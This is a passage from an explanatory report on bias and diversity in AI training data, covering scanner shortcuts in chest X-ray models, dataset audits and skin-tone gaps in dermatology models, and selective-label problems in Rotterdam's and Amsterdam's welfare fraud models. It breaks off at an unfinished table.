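The results for each scanner separately suggest another explanation:

| Training set | AUC, all test images | AUC, Philips images | AUC, Imaging Dynamics images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.796 | 0.636 | 0.525 |
| Women | 0.762 | 0.581 | 0.484 |
| Men | 0.813 | 0.667 | 0.693 |
| Philips | 0.652 | 0.607 | 0.666 |
| Imaging Dynamics | 0.546 | 0.516 | 0.569 |

Models trained on the full set had a lower AUC when tested on each scanner's images separately than on both together. This happened because 74 of the 77 test images showing a collapsed lung came from the Philips scanner, compared with only about half of the other test images. A model can therefore raise its overall AUC by giving every Philips image a higher score. Doing only this, and otherwise guessing, would give an AUC of about 0.73 without any information about the lungs.

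The full-set models seem to have learned something close to this rule. Given their results within each scanner, they must have ranked sick Philips patients above healthy Imaging Dynamics patients at least 95% of the time to reach an overall AUC of 0.796. They ranked sick Philips patients above healthy Philips patients only 64% of the time.

A model trained on one scanner cannot learn this shortcut, so most of the drop from 0.796 to 0.652 reflects the loss of the shortcut rather than of diagnostic skill. On Philips images, the full-set models and the Philips models differed by only 0.03.

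This also weakens the case for FID, which gave better scores to the sets that included both scanners, the same sets that let a model learn the shortcut. Ranking the five sets by AUC on Philips images alone lowers the correlation from 0.7 to 0.5 for FID and raises it from 0.4 to 0.7 for the Inception Score. The correlation for the number of cases is also 0.7. These figures are as unreliable as the first ones, but they show that how well each score appears to predict AUC depends on which test images are used.

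The usual indices would not have revealed the problem. The two scanners supplied almost equal numbers of training images, so the evenness score for scanners is 1.00. Even Cramér's V, which measures the association between scanner and label, is only 0.05 because collapsed lungs are rare. A table of disease rates by scanner would have exposed the difference, since 0.63% of the Philips training images showed a collapsed lung, compared with 0.08% of those from Imaging Dynamics.

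### Watching the model learn

Sourget and colleagues found the shortcut with a data map, a method from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*. Training passes through the data many times, and after each pass the researchers record the probability that the model gives to an example's correct label. Two numbers then place each example on the map:

- **Confidence** is the average of these probabilities.
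- **Variability** is their standard deviation.

An image with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 after three passes has a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.24. Swayamdipta and colleagues call examples easy to learn if they have high confidence and low variability, hard to learn if both are low, and ambiguous if variability is high. In the text datasets they studied, the hard examples often had wrong labels. A model trained on the most ambiguous third of one dataset scored 87.6% on an independent test, compared with 86.0% for a model trained on all of it. However, training failed completely when they used only a small number of the most ambiguous examples.

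Sourget and colleagues mapped the test images, whereas Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped the training examples. Three images of collapsed lungs, all from the Imaging Dynamics scanner, stood out because models trained on the full set had low confidence on them. The three no longer stood out when models were trained only on Philips images. These models were more confident about the three sick patients, even though their training data included no images from that scanner.

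Those three were the only collapsed lungs from that scanner in the test set, so they are weak evidence on their own. Moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change the scanner's AUC by 0.33. The men-only models were also trained on images from both scanners, yet they had the highest AUC on these images. The images of the thousands of healthy patients also separated by scanner on the map, which is better evidence.

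At this hospital, an Imaging Dynamics image is less likely to show a collapsed lung, so the model's low confidence about such an image is not necessarily a mistake. It becomes a mistake if the hospital starts sending different patients to that scanner or if another hospital uses the model.

### What a radiologist calls diverse

Sourget and colleagues also interviewed a doctor training in radiology, who named the scanner as the main source of diversity. Manufacturers process the raw signal differently, which changes the texture of the image. PadChest records only the scanner's manufacturer, although two scanners from the same company may process images differently.

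The resident had learned about differences between men and women mainly in how common a disease is, not in how it looks on an X-ray. Severity mattered less than the researchers had expected, because chest X-rays are too coarse to show small findings.

This is one person's opinion, but other evidence supports it. FID was about 10 and 13 for the single-scanner sets and below 3 for the single-sex sets. Alloula and colleagues also found that scanner type generally separated a model's embeddings more than sex did. But adding a scanner does not always help. In PadChest, the second scanner added 43,413 images but only 36 cases of collapsed lung, and adding these images introduced a shortcut.

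### FID in other medical studies

Studies of artificial medical images give further reason to doubt FID. In *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) added generated pictures of eyes with glaucoma to a training set that had few real ones. They compared ten versions of one image generator. As FID improved from 176 to 17, the classifiers tended to get worse, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between better FID and worse performance. For two other generators, FID was not significantly related to classifier performance. Replacing Inception with a network trained on retinal images did not solve the problem.

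*Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (2024) proposes a similar distance designed for medical images. In tests of software that converts one type of scan into another, its average correlation with performance on later tasks was −0.43, where −1 would be ideal. That is moderate, but better than FID. Both studies judged artificial images, which can have faults that real X-rays lack, so they do not directly contradict the PadChest result, but they suggest that it is unwise to choose training data by FID alone.

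### Groups that nobody recorded

PadChest records the scanner, but many datasets do not record the feature that matters. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised groups within a label that affect how well a model works.

A radiologist reviewed a model's errors in detecting collapsed lungs on the NIH X-rays and noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for untreated patients, who are in the most danger. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already treated.

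*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) later found that, in two datasets, models gave higher probabilities of a collapsed lung to X-rays showing drains. This was true for both sexes, whether or not the lung had collapsed.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to find such groups automatically, by clustering the model's embeddings. Among the collapsed lung cases, 84% of those in the low-error cluster had drains, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. On a second dataset, of bones and joints, clustering did not separate the known groups.

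*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, from October 2026, tests this approach on a larger scale. The researchers trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart in 178,684 chest X-rays. They then looked for groups in four steps:

1. A separate network called CLIP, trained on ordinary pictures and captions, produces an embedding of each X-ray in a validation set.
2. The heart model adds its own prediction for the same X-ray.
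3. A clustering program fits 15 overlapping groups to the embeddings and predictions, without using the correct answers.
4. The program assigns 22,281 test images to these groups, and the researchers measure accuracy in each one.

Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered groups, although the abstract gives the upper figure as 0.90. It ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded information such as sex, age, race and camera view.

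The lowest accuracy, 0.61, comes from a group in which the model predicted an enlarged heart for almost everyone, healthy or sick. Because the clustering uses the model's predictions, it can create such a group simply by collecting positive predictions. The model's overall results imply that roughly 60% of its positive predictions were right, so an accuracy of 0.61 in this group is unsurprising. Without this group, the lowest accuracy is 0.76, and the range is hardly wider than for the recorded groups.

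Other differences are harder to dismiss. In a group with many heavier men, the model found only about 10% of the enlarged hearts, compared with 47% overall.

### Checking groups that have no names

Nobody knows the true hidden groups in a real dataset, so the researchers checked the method in three indirect ways. First, they compared each group's recorded information with that of all other patients. The strongest links were with how staff had taken the X-ray, such as from the front or the side, rather than with patients' demographics. Some groups had no clear explanation. Two groups of side views had similar profiles but differed by 6 percentage points in accuracy.

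Second, they created their own groups by adding a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to the images. Each mark appeared on the images of 80% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones. They then trained a new model on these images, and the clustering separated all four combinations of the two marks without using any information about the marks. This confirms that the method can find strong, visible features, though real ones may be much subtler.

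Third, the researchers tried to fix the model's poor performance on one group, which contained many people with pacemakers. They retrained the model to reduce its worst error, using membership of that group in place of pacemaker labels. Balanced accuracy on the pacemaker cases rose from 70.0% to 73.2%, but only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so a gain of this size could be chance.

The groups also depend on the network that supplies the embeddings. When the researchers replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, the range of accuracy was similar, but four of the 15 groups were now linked to lung diseases, compared with none before.

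Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, object that embeddings can hide the cause of a failure, because networks learn to ignore differences that seem irrelevant to their task. They instead cluster X-rays by how much fine and coarse detail they contain. The model's AUC varied more between these clusters than between random groups of the same sizes and disease rates, sometimes nearly twice as much. But this test pooled images from four collections, so the clusters may partly reflect which collection each image came from.

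Li, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection in *Beyond Metadata*, that doctors may not understand what a cluster represents. Their method predicts familiar attributes, such as age or image quality, from the image and uses a small labelled sample to correct the predictions. The resulting groups are easier to interpret, but the method cannot discover an attribute that nobody specified beforehand.

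Diversity indices have the same limitation. The X-rays in the October study came with more than 80 kinds of recorded information, far more than most datasets have, yet some differences in accuracy matched none of them. A dataset could have perfect evenness by age, sex and race but contain almost nobody with a pacemaker. Once a doctor recognises such a group in a cluster, developers can count its members in the training sample and test whether adding more of them helps.

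## Skin-lesion images: features that stand in for the disease

Like the scanner in PadChest, many features of skin-lesion photographs can act as shortcuts, because clinics differ in their cameras, habits and patients. ICT Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes a dataset from two clinics. One mainly treated people at high risk of skin cancer, and the other was a general dermatology practice with far fewer cancers. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly placed a ruler beside lesions to track their growth. A model trained on these pictures could learn to associate a camera or a ruler with cancer.

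Suppose two clinics with different types of camera each supply 500 photographs, and 40% of the first clinic's show cancer, compared with 5% of the second's. The first clinic's camera then took 200 of the 225 photographs of cancer but only 300 of the 775 photographs of harmless lesions. A model that scored photographs by camera alone would have an AUC of 0.75. The same model would do no better than guessing on phone photographs taken at home, and worse than guessing at a hospital where the cancer ward used the second type of camera.

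The problem is the link between clinic and label. As in PadChest, checking the size of each group would not reveal it. Both clinics could have equal numbers of women and men, and equal numbers of people with light, medium and dark skin. Evenness would then be 1 for sex, skin tone and clinic, and every combination of the three would have about 83 photographs. Adding more photographs from the same two clinics would not remove the link.

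### Utility and detectability

*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025; published in npj Digital Medicine in 2026) presents G-AUDIT, a method for finding such features before anybody trains a diagnostic model. The method comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. G-AUDIT needs the images, their labels and a table of attributes, such as each patient's age or the size of each image. An attribute can act as a shortcut only if it carries information about the label and a model can detect it in the image, so G-AUDIT measures both.

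The first measure, utility, is the mutual information between attribute and label:

utility = H(label) − H(label | attribute)

H is Shannon entropy, and the last term is the average entropy of the label once the attribute is known. In the two-clinic example, the label has an entropy of 0.77 bits overall, 0.97 within the first clinic and 0.29 within the second. The average within clinics is 0.63, so knowing the camera removes 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the label. Drenkow and colleagues rescale utility so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect association.

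To measure detectability, they train a separate network to predict the attribute from the image. They split the dataset into parts, train on all but one, and predict the attribute for the part left out. They repeat this until every image has a prediction from a network that did not train on it. Detectability is the mutual information between the predicted and true values, rescaled in the same way.

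Most cancers in the example come from the first camera, so a network could predict the camera by recognising cancer. To prevent this, the researchers train one network only on malignant lesions and another only on benign ones.

Next they plot each attribute's utility against its detectability. Attributes that score high on both are the most suspect. Someone with medical knowledge then has to judge each one, because a real sign of disease would also score high on both.

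The plot doesn't show how much damage a shortcut could do, so Drenkow and colleagues added an optional calibration:

1. They add an artificial mark to the images, in a fixed place where any network can find it. At first, the mark matches the label perfectly.
2. They weaken the link by switching the mark on or off in some of the images.
3. They train a diagnostic model at each strength of the link.
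4. They test each model on images where the mark follows the same pattern as in training, and again on images where every benign lesion has the mark and no malignant one does.

The drop in AUC between the two tests is an approximate upper limit on the harm from a real attribute with the same utility.

### Experiments with planted marks

An earlier version of the method had already passed a series of tests. In *Data AUDIT*, Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023) used HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images from two sites, and kept 7,387 images, one of each lesion. In one experiment, they compressed 1,000 of the images enough to visibly reduce their quality. As they strengthened the link between compression and malignancy, the AUC fell below 0.5 on images where that link was reversed, because the models were relying more on the compression than on the lesion.

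In another experiment, the researchers left the images unchanged and assigned an imaginary attribute more often to malignant lesions than to benign ones. Networks still predicted the attribute better than chance, because they could recognise malignancy. When the researchers controlled for the malignant-or-benign label, detectability fell to about zero, as it should for an attribute that isn't in the images.

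The researchers also tested 36 combinations of mark and strength of link. The method classed 32 as visible, and the other four all involved light compression that had almost no effect on the diagnostic models. Among marks with the same utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger losses. This is good evidence that the two scores together identify features that models will rely on, although real shortcuts may be less clear-cut than planted ones.

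*ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a larger collection, ISIC 2019. The researchers added an artificial microscope artefact to 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, and the resulting models' reliance on the artefact depended on that percentage.

### The audit of ISIC 2019

ISIC 2019 is a competition dataset from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration. Its training set has 25,331 images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifier with a built-in light. Drenkow and colleagues reduced its diagnoses to malignant or benign and left out images with missing attributes. The results were:

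| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Part of the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour (Fitzpatrick type) | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The height of an image has nothing to do with cancer, but it can indicate which camera or clinic the image came from. Networks could predict the original height even after the researchers had resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels, so the resized images must still contain other cues to it.

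Even a utility of 0.05 is not negligible. In a dataset with equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, a mark on 63% of the malignant images and 37% of the benign ones would have a utility of about 0.05. In the calibration, an artificial mark with a utility at the level of these attributes lowered the model's AUC by about 0.2 when the researchers reversed the link between the mark and the diagnosis. The loss in a real clinic should be smaller, because the link is unlikely to reverse completely and the real attributes are slightly harder to detect than the mark.

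Age has the next highest utility, but it is a risk factor for skin cancer that a doctor would also consider. Pavlak and colleagues left age, sex and part of the body out of their ranking for this reason. When they audited HAM10000, they ranked the source of the image as the greatest concern, followed by skin type, rulers and surgical ink. This fits Alloula and colleagues' finding that skin-lesion models were much more sensitive to the mix of image sources than to the mix of sexes or ages.

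Skin type ranked second in HAM10000 but had no utility in ISIC 2019, which combines HAM10000 with images from other sources. The link between an attribute and a label can change whenever a developer adds or removes data, so each new version of a dataset needs a new audit.

G-AUDIT can assess only recorded attributes, and the ISIC audit did not include rulers or ink. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, have since produced a version of ISIC 2019 that marks where hair, rulers, ink and dark corners appear in the images. An auditor could now add these attributes to the audit.

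### Hospital notes and intensive care

Drenkow and colleagues also audited 5,201 passages from doctors' notes at Johns Hopkins. The labels recorded whether a passage used stigmatising language about a patient's credibility, compliance with advice, or appearance and behaviour. For the compliance and appearance labels, clinical specialty had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex.

A model that detects the specialty could still treat groups differently. All the obstetrics and gynaecology patients in these notes were female, and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. A low utility for race therefore doesn't rule out racial differences in the model's errors.

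The third audit covered 34,386 intensive-care records, which models use to predict which patients will die. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. Hospitals order tests differently, so a model that uses missing values to predict death may fail at a hospital with different routines. Ventilator use was also highly detectable, but it can be a real sign of severe illness. The worst-case loss for some attributes was again as high as 0.2 in AUC.

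High detectability means less here than for images, because a missing temperature has its own entry in the table the model receives, whereas a network has to infer from the picture which camera was used.

### Why zero utility is not reassuring

Skin colour's utility of 0.000 means that, in ISIC 2019, knowing a patient's skin type gives practically no help in predicting whether the lesion is malignant. It doesn't show whether the dataset has enough images of dark skin. Here are four imaginary datasets of 10,000 images, with utility calculated as mutual information divided by the average of the two entropies:

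| Images of dark skin | Malignant share, light skin | Malignant share, dark skin | Cancers on dark skin | Utility of skin colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 20% | 20% | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 20 | 0 |
| 100 | 20% | 0% | 0 | 0.008 |
| 5,000 | 35% | 5% | 250 | 0.13 |

The first two datasets have the same utility, but one has fifty times as many cancers on dark skin. The third has none, so a model could learn that lesions on dark skin are always harmless. Its utility is still close to zero because, as with DataEval's balance score, a small group barely affects the result. In the fourth dataset, dark skin is well represented but strongly linked to the benign label.

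Utility measures whether a model could use skin colour in place of signs of disease. Checking whether the model has enough examples of each skin colour requires a separate count. The most useful count here is the number of cancers for each skin colour, because the total number of dark-skinned patients would not distinguish the second dataset from the third.

*A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 public datasets containing 1,135,082 images. Dark skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI) accounted for 5.8% of the images, compared with an estimated 43.8% of dermatology visits worldwide. The log ratio of these shares is −2.0, which indicates greater underrepresentation than for Welsh in the voice recordings. Children accounted for 3.0% of the images, compared with 31.2% of visits. As the collections grew, the range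 of diseases shown on dark skin barely increased.

At most 3% of the images came with a recorded skin type, and software estimated the rest. The software seems reasonably reliable, since five dermatologists who checked 150 cases agreed with it about patients' attributes more than they agreed with one another. An error of a few percentage points would not eliminate a gap this large.

The worldwide figure covers all skin diseases, so it is not the right target for a dataset about cancer. Wei and Chakraborti (2025), in *Achieving Fair Skin Lesion Detection through Skin Tone Normalization and Channel Pruning*, point out that skin cancer is more common in people with less melanin, which is consistent with ISIC 2019 containing mostly light skin. A dataset that matched the skin tones of skin-cancer patients would therefore contain few dark-skinned people. To give a model enough examples of cancer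 on dark skin, developers would have to collect more than that group's share of cases.

### Three models on matched patients

A direct test of how models perform on dark skin requires patients who differ in skin tone but have similar diseases. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) built such a test in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, using 656 photographs from Stanford's clinics with every diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. For each lesion on dark skin, they looked for one on light skin with the same diagnosis, in a patient of the same sex and similar age, photographed in the same period.

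The resulting dataset, Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), has 208 photographs of light skin, 49 of them malignant, and 207 of dark skin, 48 of them malignant. Skin tone therefore has practically no utility in this comparison either. But all three models that Daneshjou and colleagues tested had a lower AUC on dark skin:

| Model | AUC reported on original test data | All of DDI | Light skin | Dark skin |
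|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The AUCs for light and dark skin each have a standard error of about 0.05 because each group has so few cancers, so the size of each AUC gap is uncertain. The differences in the share of cancers found are clearer evidence because they are too large to be due to chance. ModelDerm found 41% of the cancers on light skin and 12% on dark skin, while DeepDerm found 69% and 23%.

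All three models also did much worse on DDI than on their original test data, even for light skin, partly because DDI includes uncommon diseases that the training data mostly lacked. The HAM10000 model had also learned only from dermatoscope images, while DDI consists of ordinary close-up photographs, typically taken with a phone.

ModelDerm's gap disappeared when the researchers looked only at common diseases, but the other two models' gaps remained. ModelDerm's training images came from White and Asian patients, while the other models' came mostly from White patients. The comparison suggests that training on a wider range of skin tones helps, but the models also differed in other ways.

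Fine-tuning on DDI images closed the gap. DeepDerm's AUC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM10000 model's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. Training methods designed to make models fairer had not reduced DeepDerm's gap. These results support the view that missing data caused much of the problem, but they don't isolate the effect of skin tone, because fine-tuning also trained the models on Stanford's style of photograph and mix of diseases.

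The labels may also be a source of error. Many datasets take their labels from dermatologists' opinions of photographs instead of from biopsies. When three dermatologists judged the DDI photographs, their majority verdict identified 72% of the cancers on light skin and 59% of those on dark skin. For common diseases, the figures were 93% and 62%. A developer who collected more photographs of dark skin and labelled them this way would train the model to classify many cancers as harmless.

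### Skin tone or disease?

More recent studies still find a gap, but they disagree about its cause. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) combined six studies that reported results by skin tone. The pooled AUC was 0.89 for Fitzpatrick types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. This gap is smaller than those on DDI, but the darker group includes type IV, which is in DDI's medium group. A pooled figure also can't separate the effect of skin tone from differences in disease or photography between the groups.

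General medical models that handle both images and text have the problem too. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) tested several on ten common skin diseases. MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med both did worst on the darkest skin type, scoring 28.1% and 9.8%. The images came from Fitzpatrick17k, an online collection whose diagnoses Daneshjou and colleagues consider unreliable, so some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels.

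Google and Stanford researchers tested a model that chooses among 419 skin conditions, using cases from 22 clinics around San Francisco (Rikhye, Loh and colleagues, 2025, *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*). The model's errors were associated with the type of disease, but not with age, sex or skin type. When the researchers resampled the cases to match the mix of diseases in the training data, the share with the correct diagnosis among the model's top three rose from 74% to 84% for clinicians' photographs, and from 71% to 79% for patients' own.

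The evidence is convincing on disease but weak on skin tone, because only 63 cases were recorded as type V or VI. If accuracy in that group is about 75%, its standard error is over 5 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a gap of 10 points.

Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, tried to separate the two causes using public data. They fine-tuned one network on skin-cancer images and took three others as they were. They then kept all four fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of each. On DDI, they measured the gap between the best- and worst-served skin tones. On SCIN, a collection with a range of skin tones, they measured performance on conditions such as eczema and infections, which cancer datasets mostly lack. The scores are balanced accuracy, which gives every category equal weight:

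| Network | Cancer images | SCIN | Gap between skin tones on DDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on skin cancer | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP (varied skin images) | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| MONET (varied skin images) | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 (everyday photographs) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The cancer network lost about two thirds of its accuracy on unfamiliar diseases and did worse there than a network with no special training in dermatology. Guessing would score about 0.13 on the cancer images and 0.14 on SCIN, so a difference in chance accuracy doesn't explain the drop. The exact size of the drop is less certain because the researchers pooled HAM10000 with ISIC 2019, which already includes HAM10000, and duplicate images could have raised the score of 0.62 on the cancer images.

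The gap between skin tones had no consistent direction, since the cancer network did worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 did worst on the darkest. Kunwor and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar diseases matter more than skin tone, but their classifiers had trained on part of DDI, which includes every skin tone. Their test therefore can't show that skin tone matters little for a model that has never trained on dark skin. Their classifiers resemble the fine-tuned models in which Daneshjou and colleagues found that the gap had closed. Each group also had only 55 to 77 test images, and the medium-toned group was not matched to the others by disease.

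Both explanations could be right, since a dark-skinned patient with eczema may have a skin tone and a disease that are both rare in the training data. Kunwor and colleagues could not measure the combined effect, because DDI's images are labeled malignant or benign, while SCIN's are labeled by type of disease. Measuring it would require a dataset that records both skin tone and diagnosis for each patient, with the same set of diagnoses for every skin tone.

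## Welfare fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam: learning only from people who were investigated

DDI, the skin-lesion test set, includes only lesions that a doctor found suspicious enough to biopsy. Welfare fraud data have the same problem on a larger scale, since a city learns whether someone broke the rules only if an official decides to investigate. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, call such results selective labels, because past decisions determine whose outcomes are known. Lenders likewise learn who repays only among the people they lent to. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples in hiring, medical testing and financial auditing.

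### Equal cheating, unequal records

Suppose groups A and B each have 10,000 people on welfare, and 10% of each group break the rules. The city investigates A five times as often as B, choosing people at random within each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 1,000 | 200 |
| Offences found | 100 | 20 |
| Offences found per 10,000 recipients | 100 | 20 |
| Offences found per 100 investigations | 10 | 10 |

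If a developer treats everyone the city didn't investigate as honest, the model will learn that people in group A are five times as likely to cheat. The developer can easily avoid this distortion of the raw counts by training only on the 1,200 people the city did investigate, among whom the two groups have the same offence rate. Rotterdam and Amsterdam both trained their models on past investigations.

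A subtler problem remains if investigators choose cases by tips or hunches. Suppose only 200 of the investigations in A are random, while the other 800 follow tips from neighbours, and 35% of the tips are right. The city then finds 20 + 280 = 300 offences among 1,000 people in A, a rate of 30%, while the rate in B is still 10%. A model trained only on investigated people will now learn that A is three times as likely to cheat. In general,

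offence rate among those investigated = true rate × (share of offenders investigated / share of everyone investigated)

In A, the city investigated 30% of the offenders and 10% of everyone, so the apparent rate is three times the true rate. In B, both shares are 2%, so the apparent rate is correct. Under this formula, the error depends on how well the city picks out a group's offenders, not on how often it investigates the group.

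The error can also favour the group with more investigations. If the city checked 1,000 people in A without good reason and 200 in B only after tips, the fraud rates among those checked would be 10% for A and 35% for B, and A would look more honest. The number of investigations alone therefore doesn't show which group a model will treat unfairly.

Importance weighting can't correct this, because it assumes that records relate to the label in the same way in the sample and the population. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on two conditions to draw exact conclusions from selective labels. Among people with identical records, who gets investigated must be unrelated to who cheated, and every kind of person must have some chance of being investigated. Tips violate the first condition because investigators act on information the model never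 receives. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that standard corrections often fail even when officials rely only on the records.

### How feedback enlarges the skew

Suppose the model then chooses 1,200 people to investigate each year, and the results go into its training data. If it learns from raw counts, it chooses only people from A, and investigators find 120 more offences there each year. Known offences in A rise from 100 to 220 after one year and 340 after two, while those in B stay at 20, although the groups still cheat at the same rate.

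Training only on investigated people changes this pattern. In the example with tips, A starts with 300 offences in 1,000 investigations. Each year, the training data gain 1,200 people from A and nobody from B. Investigations of these people find offences at the true rate of 10%, so A's recorded rate falls to 19% after one year and 16% after two. It never falls below B's 10%, so the model continues to choose people from A.

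### Rotterdam

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. In 2017 it began using a model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to choose which of them to investigate for fraud. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED later obtained the model under freedom-of-information law. They also got the training data, which the city had accidentally left in the code of a file containing charts.

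Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the model used 315 facts about each person, such as age, sex, Dutch skills and financial problems. It combined 500 small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, into a risk score between 0 and 1. Each year the city investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), which republishes WIRED's story, 54 of the 315 facts came from caseworkers' personal judgements. In one comment field, any remark counted as 1 and a blank as 0, so praise and criticism had the same effect.

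The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. The city had chosen some at random, some after anonymous tips and some in themed checks, such as checks on all the men in one postcode. The training data for later versions also included cases that the model had selected, as in the feedback example.

The label also did not distinguish deliberate fraud from an honest mistake on a form. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), a draft report by the city's project team, explains that the team could not always prove intent, so the team counted any case in which the city had reclaimed money or had changed or ended a benefit.

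The training data included very few people from some groups. People under 27 made up 6.9% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a proportional sample would have included about 880 of them, but the training data had 52. Age was still the most important variable in the model, with nearly three times the influence of the next one, and younger people got higher scores. This was partly because the sample of young people was too small to be useful, which is the explanation WIRED gives. But older people in the data must also have contributed, because Braun and colleagues found that scores fell steadily with age.

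Braun and colleagues ran the model on copies of the training data that differed in one respect. The same people were 2.2 times as likely to rank in the riskiest tenth when the data listed their Dutch as poor instead of good. Changing everyone from a man to a woman made this 1.25 times as likely, and changing everyone from a single Dutch man to a migrant mother made it more than five times as likely. Parents and people with money problems also scored high.

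These results show that the model treated groups differently, but not that its scores were wrong. The city did not release the investigations' outcomes, so the journalists could not check whether people with high scores had broken the rules more often.

### What Rotterdam's own trial found

Rotterdam ran a fairly good test of its model in 2017. Investigators checked 151 people drawn from the thousand highest scores and 101 recipients drawn at random, without knowing who was in which group. They ended a benefit or reclaimed money in 40.4% of the high-scoring cases and 30.7% of the random ones, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.13). But they ended benefits clearly more often among the high scorers (22.5% against 8.9%). The trial suggests that the early version was somewhat better than "essentially random guessing", which is what the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell called the model after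 looking at a later performance chart.

The trial also showed a sign of feedback. All the high scorers had been investigated before, compared with 31% of the random group. The model had been trained on people the city had suspected before, and its high scores were leading investigators back to them.

Two other findings suggest that the model's risk scores were unstable or partly measured something other than risk. Women were underrepresented among the high scorers (44%, against 58% of the random group), whereas the version that the journalists tested gave women higher scores than men. High scorers were more likely to have left welfare for work or study before the checks began (8% against 3%), and the project team suspected that the model was partly detecting people who were about to find a job.

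### Why Rotterdam stopped

Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie* summarises a critical report that the city's audit office published in April 2021. The report warned that the model could produce biased results, for example by using poor literacy as a stand-in for other characteristics, and that the city had too few safeguards against this. People called in for an interview also could not find out what part the model had played. FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), a trade union federation and a civil rights group, asked the city council to halt such profiling until it was clear whether the practice could be lawful.

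Rotterdam suspended the model later that year. The city told the journalists that its own tests had found similar bias, which it could not remove despite changing the selection of variables four times. By then, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, the city had investigated thousands of people because of high scores and ended the benefits of hundreds. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) shows that the city was developing a replacement in January 2023.

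### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began work on its own model, Smart Check, in 2019. That year the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how the city tried to do better.

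Amsterdam's Smart Check screened new applications, whereas Rotterdam's model scored people already on welfare. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of those it investigated, and it expected to save €2.4 million a year. The model used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. Staff could see how each fact contributed to a score.

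Amsterdam's model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it also had selective labels. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The city admitted that staff had to use their own interpretation when labelling cases.

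Before using the model on live applications, the city ran it on those from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Results for the first version show how much depends on the definition of fairness:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
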